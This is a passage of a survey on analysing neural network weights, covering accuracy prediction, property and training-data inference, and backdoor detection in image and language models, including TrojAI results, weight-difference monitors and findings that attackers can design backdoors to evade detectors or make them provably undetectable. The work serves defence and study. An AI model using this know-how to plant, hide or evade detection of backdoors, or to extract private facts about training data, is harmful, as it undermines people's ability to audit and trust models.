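The ResNet zoo has five checkpoints per run, so some of these scores may come from telling early checkpoints from late ones. Kozyra and Bronstein avoid this by using one checkpoint per run. They trained 1,200 vision transformers across 100 architectures and tested how well a meta-model ranks the 12 networks of each unseen architecture by average loss. The larger of their two encoders had a τ of 0.80, and the best of the other encoders had 0.55. On architectures larger than any in the training set, the scores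 were 0.75 and 0.58.

This is strong evidence of transfer between sizes, but it doesn't show what the encoder detects. Every architecture was trained with the same 12 recipes, which combine four amounts of training data with three learning rates. A meta-model that identified the recipe could rank the networks well from that alone, and the main comparison doesn't include a predictor given only the recipe. The scores also come from one training run per encoder and only 15 test architectures.

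### Measures that need no meta-model

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney use a fixed formula instead of a trained predictor. They compute the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and square them. In well-trained layers, the density of these squared values λ often falls off roughly as λ^(−α). Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4. Their theory associates smaller values of α, within a certain range, with better networks. Unterthiner and colleagues cite Martin and Mahoney's finding that such measures correlate well with the performance of leading vision and language models of the time.

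Singular values stay the same when neurons are reordered, and they can differ between matrices with identical layer statistics. In the earlier example, the first matrix of network A has singular values of 1 and 1, while that of network B has √2 and 0. But the formula treats each matrix separately, so it does not account for which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron. The formula requires no model zoo, but it can only rank networks because α is not an accuracy.

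In the 2020 competition *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, entrants submitted programs that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number. The organizers scored how well this number tracked the generalization gap among networks that shared some of their training settings. Comparing such networks made it harder for a program to score well by detecting, for example, how deep a network was. The programs could run the networks, and the winning team used the hidden layers' responses to training images.

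### Failed runs and telltale settings

A high R² is easy to achieve when the networks include both failed and successful ones. Suppose five networks have accuracies of 10%, 12%, 68%, 70% and 72%. A predictor that outputs 11% for the two failures and 70% for the others has an R² of 0.998, but its predictions don't show which of the three working networks is best.

Many networks in the Small CNN Zoo do little better than guessing. On its three datasets with equally common classes, the distribution of accuracies peaks near 10%, which is chance level. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the optimizers Adam or RMSProp, Unterthiner and colleagues found a group with near-chance accuracy whose largest last-layer bias was below 0.1, while in all the other networks it was above 0.1. The biases start at zero, so a small maximum probably means the last layer learned very little.

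Training settings account for much of the remaining variation. On CIFAR-10, a predictor given only the settings had an R² of 0.934, most of the score achieved with layer statistics. Layer statistics left 1.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for the settings, so the weights do contain information about accuracy that this predictor could not get from the settings.

R² also falls when the networks' accuracies are closer together, even if the predictions are just as precise. With a typical error of 1.5 points, R² would be about 0.91 if the accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, 0.44 if it were 2 points, and close to zero if it were 1.5 points. Someone choosing between well-trained networks usually faces a narrow range like this, so R² measured on the full zoo is a poor guide to how useful the predictor would be.

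The small CNNs also hardly overfit, so their training and test accuracies are nearly equal. A predictor trained on them cannot learn to distinguish a network that generalizes from one that has memorized its training data. Predicting test accuracy well on this zoo is therefore not evidence that a meta-model can predict generalization.

### Unfamiliar datasets and architectures

Unterthiner and colleagues tested each predictor on networks trained on the other datasets, without any adjustment. Kendall's τ fell from between 0.85 and 0.93 on familiar datasets to between 0.60 and 0.80 on unfamiliar ones:

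| Predictor trained on | MNIST networks | Fashion-MNIST networks | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The predicted accuracies themselves were often far off. Most MNIST networks exceed 60% accuracy, while no CIFAR-10 network does, so a predictor trained on one collection predicts accuracies in the wrong range for the other.

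The rankings are surprisingly good for networks trained on unfamiliar images, but all four collections use the same ranges of training settings. Eilertsen and colleagues found in their own collection of networks that settings that work well on one dataset tend to work well on others. A predictor that only recognized poor settings would also transfer to new datasets, so the experiment cannot show whether the predictor relies on these settings or on a more general sign of quality in the weights.

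Changes in architecture can cause larger drops. In a separate test on MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, predictors had a τ of 0.92 to 0.94 on networks of the width they were trained on, but a predictor trained on MLPs with 8 neurons per hidden layer had a τ of 0.76 on MLPs with 16 and 0.56 on MLPs with 64. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a different task, identifying the image that an INR stores. Under the standard parameterization, accuracy fell considerably on wider INRs, by more than their poorer quality could explain.

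The hardest transfer test used 216 ResNets, some of which classified all their training images correctly. The predictor, trained on last-layer statistics of small CNNs, ranked their test accuracies with a τ of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three network widths. It ranked their training accuracies slightly better, with 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50. Ranking the ResNets by training accuracy, which their developers would already know, gave a τ of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64 for test accuracy.

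### Comparison with testing on labelled examples

The obvious alternative to predicting accuracy from weights is to run the network on labelled images. If its true accuracy is p, testing it on n random images estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points.

On the networks it was designed for, the best predictor from Unterthiner and colleagues has a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Estimating accuracy that closely by testing the network itself would take about 400 labelled images for a network that is right 10% of the time and about 1,150 for one that is right half the time. On MNIST, the predictor's typical error is about 2.5 percentage points, and testing a network with 90% accuracy on 145 labelled images would match it.

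Those labelled images must already exist, however, because training the meta-model required the measured test accuracies of 15,000 networks. Computing layer statistics for each further network takes little compute, but it replaces only a short test run. On a new dataset or architecture, the meta-model's error can grow without warning, while the standard-error formula for the labelled test still holds. A few hundred images can't reliably show which of two similarly accurate networks is better either. If two networks have accuracies of 90% and 91%, testing each on 300 separate images gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference.

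A meta-model is easier to justify when the labels are no longer available or when a test cannot yet measure the quantity of interest. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts the future or final accuracy of an unfinished run from its current checkpoint and, optionally, earlier ones, whereas testing on labelled examples measures only current performance. The natural competitor is learning-curve extrapolation, which researchers were already using to stop unpromising runs years before the first weight-based accuracy predictors.

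## Inferring what a network was trained on

An investigator may want to know which dataset or classes a network learned from, how many training examples there were, what proportion of them had some attribute, or which individual examples the dataset contained. Identifying individual examples is the hardest of these tasks. Naming 50 classes out of 100 takes about 96 bits of information, while picking out 10,000 training texts from a pool of a million takes about 81,000. A single example also affects the weights less than a class does. If a network learned 50 classes from 10,000 examples, each class made up about 2% of the training data and each example 0.01%.

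### Property inference

Property inference uses a meta-model to find out whether a training set had a particular property. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method. The investigator builds many datasets, some with the property and some without, and trains a model on each. The investigator then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart by their parameters, and applies it to the target model. This requires the target's parameters, knowledge of its learning algorithm, and data similar to what it may have been trained on. The investigator can use the same procedure to look for poisoned training data, which can install a backdoor.

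In one experiment, Ateniese and colleagues tried to detect speech recognizers that had learned only from speakers of Indian English. The recognizers were hidden Markov models, an older kind of statistical model, and had never received accents as labels. For each phoneme (a basic speech sound), they stored the means and variances of 25 acoustic features. The meta-classifier, a decision tree, classified one phoneme at a time and was correct for 90.7% of 1,016 test cases, compared with 76% for always answering "not Indian". Using only the five phonemes that differed most between the groups raised accuracy to 97.5%.

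This was an easy version of the problem, because each training set contained either only Indian English or none. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that commercial products would be unlikely to use models trained on such biased data. They also detected Google traffic in the training data of support vector machines, but these models store some of their training examples, so the meta-classifier received real training data as input.

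Neural networks don't store examples in this way, and the arbitrary order of their neurons makes the weights harder to compare. *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) addressed the ordering problem five years before the equivariant designs described earlier, by treating the neurons in each layer as a set. Its meta-classifier applies the same small function to every neuron and adds up the results, so the order doesn't matter. Ganju's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared sets with graphs and sorted lists of neurons, using synthetic data, US census records and handwritten digits, and found that sets worked best. According to *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023), later attacks that used a model's parameters all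 adopted the permutation-invariant representation.

Most of these studies addressed yes-or-no questions. An investigator can also estimate a proportion, such as the share of women in a dataset, by training networks on datasets with several known shares, then training a meta-model to classify the networks by share. Berthold (2025) extended property inference to more than two classes, which makes this possible. Networks trained on datasets with 50% and 60% women probably differ much less than the recognizers in the accent experiment, so the task is harder.

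### Why fine-tunes of one base model are easier

Most public models are fine-tunes of a few popular base models. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) calls a base model and its descendants a Model Tree. It found that training data is much easier to identify when the models come from the same tree.

In one experiment, 500 small ResNets started from different random weights, and another 500 started from the same network, which had trained for one epoch on other classes. Each ResNet learned 25 classes picked at random from the same 50, and a linear meta-model predicted which 25 from the ResNet's weights. It was 84.4% accurate on the networks with a shared start and 50.2% accurate on the others, about the same as guessing (50%). Training the meta-model on more networks from the same tree (a group with a shared start) improved its accuracy, but adding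 1,050 networks from three other trees to the original 350 lowered accuracy on the first tree from 84.4% to 72.4%.

*The Reference Matters* explains this by writing a fine-tuned weight matrix as the base matrix plus a change, W = W₀ + Δ. Models in the same tree share W₀, so they differ only in Δ, which depends on what they learned. Between trees, the differences in W₀ can be much larger than Δ, as they were in the ViT zoo of Falk and colleagues.

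### ProbeX

A linear meta-model needs a separate coefficient for every pair of a weight and a possible class. For a 768 by 768 matrix and 100 classes, that is about 59 million coefficients. Horwitz and colleagues designed ProbeX (Probing Experts) to need far fewer. Earlier probing methods run the whole subject network on each probe, but ProbeX only multiplies the weight matrix W of one hidden layer by learned probe vectors u₁, u₂ and so on:

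y = T Σₗ Mₗ ReLU(VᵀWuₗ)

The product Wuₗ is the layer's response to probe l. A matrix V, shared by all probes, shortens this response, and a smaller matrix Mₗ, specific to each probe, then processes it. The sum of the results over all probes is a code for the subject network, which T turns into one score per class. Training adjusts the probes and all these matrices together. ProbeX has 2.3 million parameters for each tree and trains in under ten minutes on a small GPU.

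ProbeX is not permutation-invariant, because reordering the neurons would change Wuₗ. It relies on models in the same tree having their neurons in the same order. For a collection with several trees, Horwitz and colleagues train a separate ProbeX for each and assign every new model to the tree whose average weights are closest to its own.

They tested ProbeX on 4,000 image classifiers from four trees. The base models were a ResNet, a ViT pretrained with labels, and two ViTs pretrained without labels, called MAE and DINO. Each classifier learned 50 random classes out of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the meta-model had to answer yes or no for each class. The table also includes two later methods that *The Reference Matters* tested on the same collection:

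| Method | ResNet | ViT with labels | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 63.1% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Linear meta-model | 71.3% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| ProbeX | 84.2% | 88.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| *What Linear Probes Miss* | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| *The Reference Matters* | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Layer statistics predict accuracy very well, but here they do little better than guessing on the ViTs. Even the best scores leave about three wrong answers per ResNet and about 21 for DINO.

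*What Linear Probes Miss* adds responses from Wᵀ, WWᵀ and WᵀW, because different matrices can give the same responses to a limited number of probes. *The Reference Matters* keeps this design but first subtracts the base model's contribution. For ResNets, this alone raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8%, while subtracting a random matrix of the same norm gave 91.2%. Subtraction only shifts each response by a constant, but letting the meta-model learn that constant, starting from zero, left accuracy at 91.1%. Subtraction therefore seems to help by making the differences between models easier to learn. The best version learns what to subtract, starting from the average of the training models, so it doesn't need the base model's weights.

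ProbeX can also recognize classes it wasn't trained on. Horwitz and colleagues trained 10,000 LoRA adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on five to ten pictures of one kind of object or animal. They trained ProbeX to turn an adapter's weights into a vector close to the one produced for the class name by CLIP, a model that links images with text. To classify a new adapter, they chose the name with the closest vector. ProbeX was right 89.8% of the time when choosing among 30 unfamiliar classes and 50.5% of the time among 150. The method in *The Reference Matters* reached 98.5% with 150 classes. In preliminary tests on ordinary image classifiers, this approach failed for unfamiliar classes. Results for adapters also depend on the data. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) predicted facial features much better than emotions.

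A method that works within trees can cover many public models. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face with information about their pretraining, and found that 20 trees contained half of them. But each new tree requires its own ProbeX and a new set of fine-tunes with known training data. Producing those fine-tunes probably takes far more work than training ProbeX.

### Asking a language model

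Researchers have also asked general-purpose language models to infer training data from weights, but the answers may reflect which kinds of data are common rather than what is in the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so its five correct answers don't show that it can recognize English from weights.

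Claude did better with networks that played Atari games, naming the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. For Breakout and Pong, it found which bytes of the console's memory had the largest weights and matched them to memory layouts it recalled. It also identified all ten untrained networks in the study. Kundu was replicating work by Takehi and others, in which GPT-6 Astra named the correct training language in all six attempts. The two studies used different networks, so the results don't show which language model is better at this.

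### Dataset size

The size of a small fine-tuning set can affect how far the weights move. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of different sizes and found that smaller sets moved the weights further. They attribute this to models overfitting faster on fewer images.

Their method, DSiRe, computes the singular values of each matrix in a LoRA adapter. For each layer, it finds the adapter with the most similar singular values among those with known dataset sizes. Each layer votes for the size it found, and the most common answer wins. In the main tests, the known adapters came from 15 groups of images, and the test adapters came from 35 others:

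| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error | Average error using only the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.8 | 68.6 |

For comparison, always guessing three images in the first test would give an average error of 1.5. Accuracy is higher in the other tests partly because the possible sizes are further apart. DSiRe can predict only sizes that appear in its training data, so it could never predict 25 images in the second test or 300 in the third.

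The known adapters must also come from a similar training procedure, since other settings affect the size of an update. Using random seeds instead of one fixed seed lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points in the second test. Randomly flipping the images during fine-tuning, a common way to add variety, lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 59.7%.

Salama and colleagues suggest that a photo agency could use dataset size to bill customers for the images they train on. Knowing the size would also help with membership inference, which tests whether a particular example was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model has an unusually low loss on it. An attacker who knows the size can stop searching after finding that many examples.

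### Selecting likely training text

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that uses the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base to find likely training text, without a trained meta-model. Training on a text moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss, so SELECT looks for texts whose combined effect would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

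In a simplified example with two weights, suppose fine-tuning moved them in the direction (1, 1), and three candidate texts would move them by (2, 0.5), (2, 0.4) and (0.3, 2). The first two texts match the direction best individually, but their sum, (4, 0.9), mostly changes the first weight. The first and third add up to (2.3, 2.5), which is almost exactly the right direction. SELECT therefore adds texts one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. To save computation, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses them. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

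Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the real training set. A new model trained on them reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for randomly chosen passages and 88.3% for the real training data. The fine-tuned model labeled both the selected and the random passages, so the improvement comes from the selection. Choosing the texts that individually matched best gave only 48.0%. The gap to the real data was much larger on a task with 14 topics, where SELECT reached 59.9% and the real data 88.0%.

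These results show that SELECT finds useful substitutes, but not that it recovers the original texts. Its passages were only slightly closer in meaning to the real news articles than random passages were, with a measured distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11. When Morris and colleagues added real training texts to the candidates in another test, the selected set became more like the original as the share of real texts increased, but this doesn't establish whether any one text was in the training set.

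SELECT needs the weights of both models, the ability to run them and compute gradients, and a suitable pool of candidates. With film reviews as candidates, accuracy on the news task was only 36.3%. Morris and colleagues also assume that the investigator knows the optimizer, though assuming the wrong one made little difference in their tests.

### Audits and privacy

| Method | Access to the subject network | Other requirements |
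|---|---|---|
| Property inference | All parameters | The learning algorithm, and data for training many comparison models |
| ProbeX | Weights of one layer | Fine-tunes of the same base model with known training classes |
| DSiRe | The LoRA adapter | Adapters with known dataset sizes from a similar training procedure |
| SELECT | Weights of the model and its base, and the ability to run them | Candidate texts and details of the training |

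All four methods need a model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on models that companies offer only through an online service. They are better suited to public repositories, where users could search for models that have learned a particular class, and operators could look for models whose training data doesn't match their descriptions. Methods that describe a fine-tune in words could make such searches more flexible.

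The evidence is much weaker for enforcing licences. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 models were trained on a photographer's archive, and a meta-model is right 97% of the time for both those models and the rest. It would correctly flag 97 models and wrongly flag 297, so about three quarters of its flags would be false. A flag could justify asking for training records, but it wouldn't prove a violation. The archive may also contain the same kinds of pictures as other sources, so recognizing a class doesn't show where the pictures came from. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could also make it harder, since even flipping images weakened DSiRe considerably.

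The privacy risk is greatest when a general fact about the training data is sensitive. A company may want to hide which customers or regions its data came from, and a medical model could reveal something about a group of patients without identifying any of them. Differential privacy, a standard protection, limits how much one person's record can change the trained model. As Ateniese and colleagues point out, it isn't designed to hide facts about the dataset as a whole. For example, removing one recording from the accent experiment would still leave a training set made up entirely of Indian English.

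Current methods mostly recover coarse facts, which *The Reference Matters* cites as a limit on the risk. But anyone who publishes weights also exposes them to later methods. Between 2024 and 2026, the best accuracy at identifying the training classes of the same ResNets rose from 84.2% to 97.3%.

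## Detecting backdoors from weights

A backdoor detector decides whether a network has hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. Attackers usually plant such behaviour, also called a Trojan, by adding poisoned examples to the training data. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might learn to classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign, while still recognizing ordinary stop signs.

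Ordinary tests rarely include a backdoor's trigger, and trying every candidate isn't practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion three-token phrases. Examining the weights is therefore attractive, since they must contain whatever produces the behaviour.

### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored networks

The most common approach is to build a model zoo of clean and backdoored networks and train a classifier to tell them apart. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), one of two early methods that used learned probes. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained many small networks, gave some of them backdoors with randomly chosen settings, and then optimized ten probe inputs together with a classifier that takes the networks' responses as input. MNTD only needs to run the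 suspect network and have a set of clean data 2% of the size of the original training set.

Its average AUC was 0.97 across image, speech, text and tabular tasks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also learned a set of probe images and tested them on thousands of CNNs. Their backdoored training networks all had square triggers with fixed patterns, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). Neither method's probes have to contain the trigger. They presumably work because training on poisoned data changes a network's responses even to inputs without the trigger, so a backdoor that changes those responses less would be harder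 to detect this way.

Langosco and five coauthors instead trained a meta-model on the weights of about 4,000 clean and backdoored CNNs that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. It was more than 99% accurate when the test networks had triggers from the same distribution as the training networks, but had only "some success" with other kinds of backdoor. The weaker result is more relevant in practice, because a real attacker chooses the trigger. High accuracy on familiar backdoors in small networks is also less surprising than it sounds, because *MLDS* (2021) had already reported that several standard classifiers, trained on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks of each type, worked well for four of five network types.

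### The TrojAI competition

In 2019, the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced TrojAI, a research programme that held a long series of backdoor-detection competitions. In most rounds, the organizers released networks labelled as clean or backdoored, then ran the contestants' detectors on hidden ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), divides the main methods into weight analysis and trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave.

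In some image classifiers, a backdoor leaves a trace in the weights of the last layer. If the trigger makes the network assign every image to one class, the network has to associate that class with the features of all kinds of images. The weights into that class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, and a standard outlier test can identify it. This method works only when the backdoor targets the same class for every image.

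Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that average weight norms were useless for detecting backdoors in a set of ResNets from TrojAI. The norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped too much, even though backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights because they react strongly to a small trigger. A set of decision trees given the norm of each weight array separately was right 64% of the time.

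Huster and colleagues did much better with individual weights. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained model, rescaled each array, and selected the 1,000 weights that best separated the clean and backdoored training networks. A linear classifier then made the prediction from those weights. The table compares its AUC with that of the best competing method in each round:

| Round | Task of the networks | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
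|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and data distribution. The linear classifier did little better than guessing, and the only method with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

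The classifier also depends on each weight having the same meaning in every network, which isn't true of networks that start from different random weights. For these, Huster and colleagues sorted the values within each array, which removes the effect of neuron order but, like layer statistics, loses the connections between neurons:

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
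|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs for handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViTs for traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNets for street scenes | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNets for street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ViTs for street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improved detection for most of the randomly initialized networks and worsened it for all the fine-tuned ones, whose neurons already have a common order. The high scores after sorting show that a detector can recognize backdoored networks from the distribution of their weights alone, without capturing how the backdoor works.

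The method sometimes detects backdoors whose triggers it wasn't trained on. In a test on networks that classify clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one of two trigger patterns and tested it on the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

Another TrojAI team tried permutation-invariant meta-models. In a cybersecurity round with small networks, a version that took the raw weights as input had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights already required more than 24 GB of GPU memory.

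Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and is much less effective on large, complex ones. The effect of a backdoor's reliability on detection varied between rounds. In a question-answering round, detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. In a later language-model round, the official test used backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC. On 12 further models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

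### Comparing a language model with its base

When a suspect language model is a fine-tune of a public base model, an investigator can examine the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use it to monitor a model while it runs, without any labelled examples of backdoors. They write the weight difference ΔW of a matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the numbers σᵢ are the singular values, largest first, and uᵢ and vᵢ are directions of length one. For an input a, fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output by ΔW·a, which moves it along uᵢ by σᵢ(vᵢᵀa). The directions with the largest σᵢ are therefore good candidates for behaviour that the model learned during fine-tuning. The method takes 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

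As the model processes ordinary prompts, the monitor compares the token vectors with each direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If the similarity with one direction has always been between −0.1 and 0.2 and a new prompt reaches 0.6, the monitor flags that prompt.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more prompts. Among n similar prompts, the latest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value in a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance that it sets any new record is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate can be much lower because one unusual prompt may set many records at once.

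Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on 13 backdoored models, using prompts that combined a harmful request with the trigger:

| How the models acquired the backdoor | Models | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 44–100% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 5 | 99–100% | 0.5–0.8% |

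The monitor flagged at least 99% of the triggered prompts for ten of the models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, quotes a range of 56% to 100% for the method, apparently from a revised version of the paper. In nine models, removing the flagged directions from the token vectors completely disabled the backdoor.

These figures apply to the first use of a trigger. The monitor widens its normal range after every alarm, so it may miss later uses. It also detects triggered prompts rather than backdoored models, so it cannot warn anyone before the trigger appears. That makes it more useful to a company running a model than to a repository screening uploads.

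*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) converts similar directions into ranked lists of vocabulary tokens for screening. The researchers tested the method on backdoored versions of a four-billion-parameter language model. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version of the method placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens. This shows that the weights contain information about the backdoor, but it isn't yet detection, because the researchers had to know which word to look for.

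Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, but it did not show whether the phrase activated anything harmful. Comparing a model only with its base model cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a harmless phrase learned during fine-tuning.

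Khilar's method identifies one of the trigger's tokens by running the base model once, without running the suspect model. For every token, it measures how strongly the weight difference in early layers acts on that token's vector. By itself this measurement is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes.

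The method therefore compares each token's score with the same token's scores in a few clean fine-tunes. Suppose a common token scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.9 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its score is only half a standard deviation above normal. A trigger token that scores 2.0 but averages 1.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, is ten standard deviations above normal, so it ranks far higher.

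For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. However, restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Larger models and undetectable backdoors

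Results for small language models may not carry over to larger ones. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues correctly classified every test adapter for three base models with two to three billion parameters (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026). But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), the AUC of a weight-based detector fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The second figure is a rough estimate because the comparison included only four clean adapters. In the larger model, the random seed affected the weights more than the amount of poisoned data did. A detector that ran the adapters on test prompts still worked on the larger model without adjustment.

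Detection is also harder when no trusted base model is available. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this case by building about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three prompt-optimization methods never recovered a trigger and instead found general ways to make the models misbehave. Testing about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one recovered triggers wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

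An attacker who knows how a detector works can often design a backdoor to evade it, as Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. each found with their own methods. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can find some backdoors, even with full access to the model. Their proofs cover models based on random Fourier features (fixed random waves whose outputs a linear classifier combines) and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Khilar cites later extensions to pretrained CNNs, vision transformers and a class of deep feedforward networks, but notes that all these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. They therefore don't rule out detecting backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data.

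### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Rare backdoors cause the same problem as in the earlier licensing example, where most alarms were false. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a detector catches 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a repository of 100,000 models, the result would be:

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
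| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Small test sets also cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters for each base model, but the true rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. At 6%, fewer than 2% of the alarms in the repository example would be real, even if the detector caught every backdoor.

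Some clean models are also hard to distinguish from backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", which arise when a network learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts much like a planted trigger, and they often caused false alarms in TrojAI.

A weight-based detector can still narrow the search. In the example, it reduces 100,000 models to 1,098 and misses one backdoored model. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 98 of the 99 backdoored models and about 10 of the 999 clean ones, so about 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. Reese and colleagues suggest trigger inversion as the second test because it produces a candidate trigger that an investigator can try on the model. However, natural Trojans could cause false alarms in both tests, so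 the actual share of real alarms would probably be lower.

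## Classifying low-rank adapters from their weights

LoRA adapters have become one of the main kinds of data for meta-models. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues report in *Adapters as Data* (2026) that public repositories host hundreds of thousands of them. An adapter is small enough for a meta-model to process in full, even when the base model has billions of parameters. Adapters for the same base model are also easy to compare, since each contains only what fine-tuning changed.

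Many adapters come with little documentation. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, point out that people who download an adapter for an image generator have to generate pictures to find out what it does. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) instead used the weights of 3,360 image-generation adapters to group them by style.

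### One update, many factorizations

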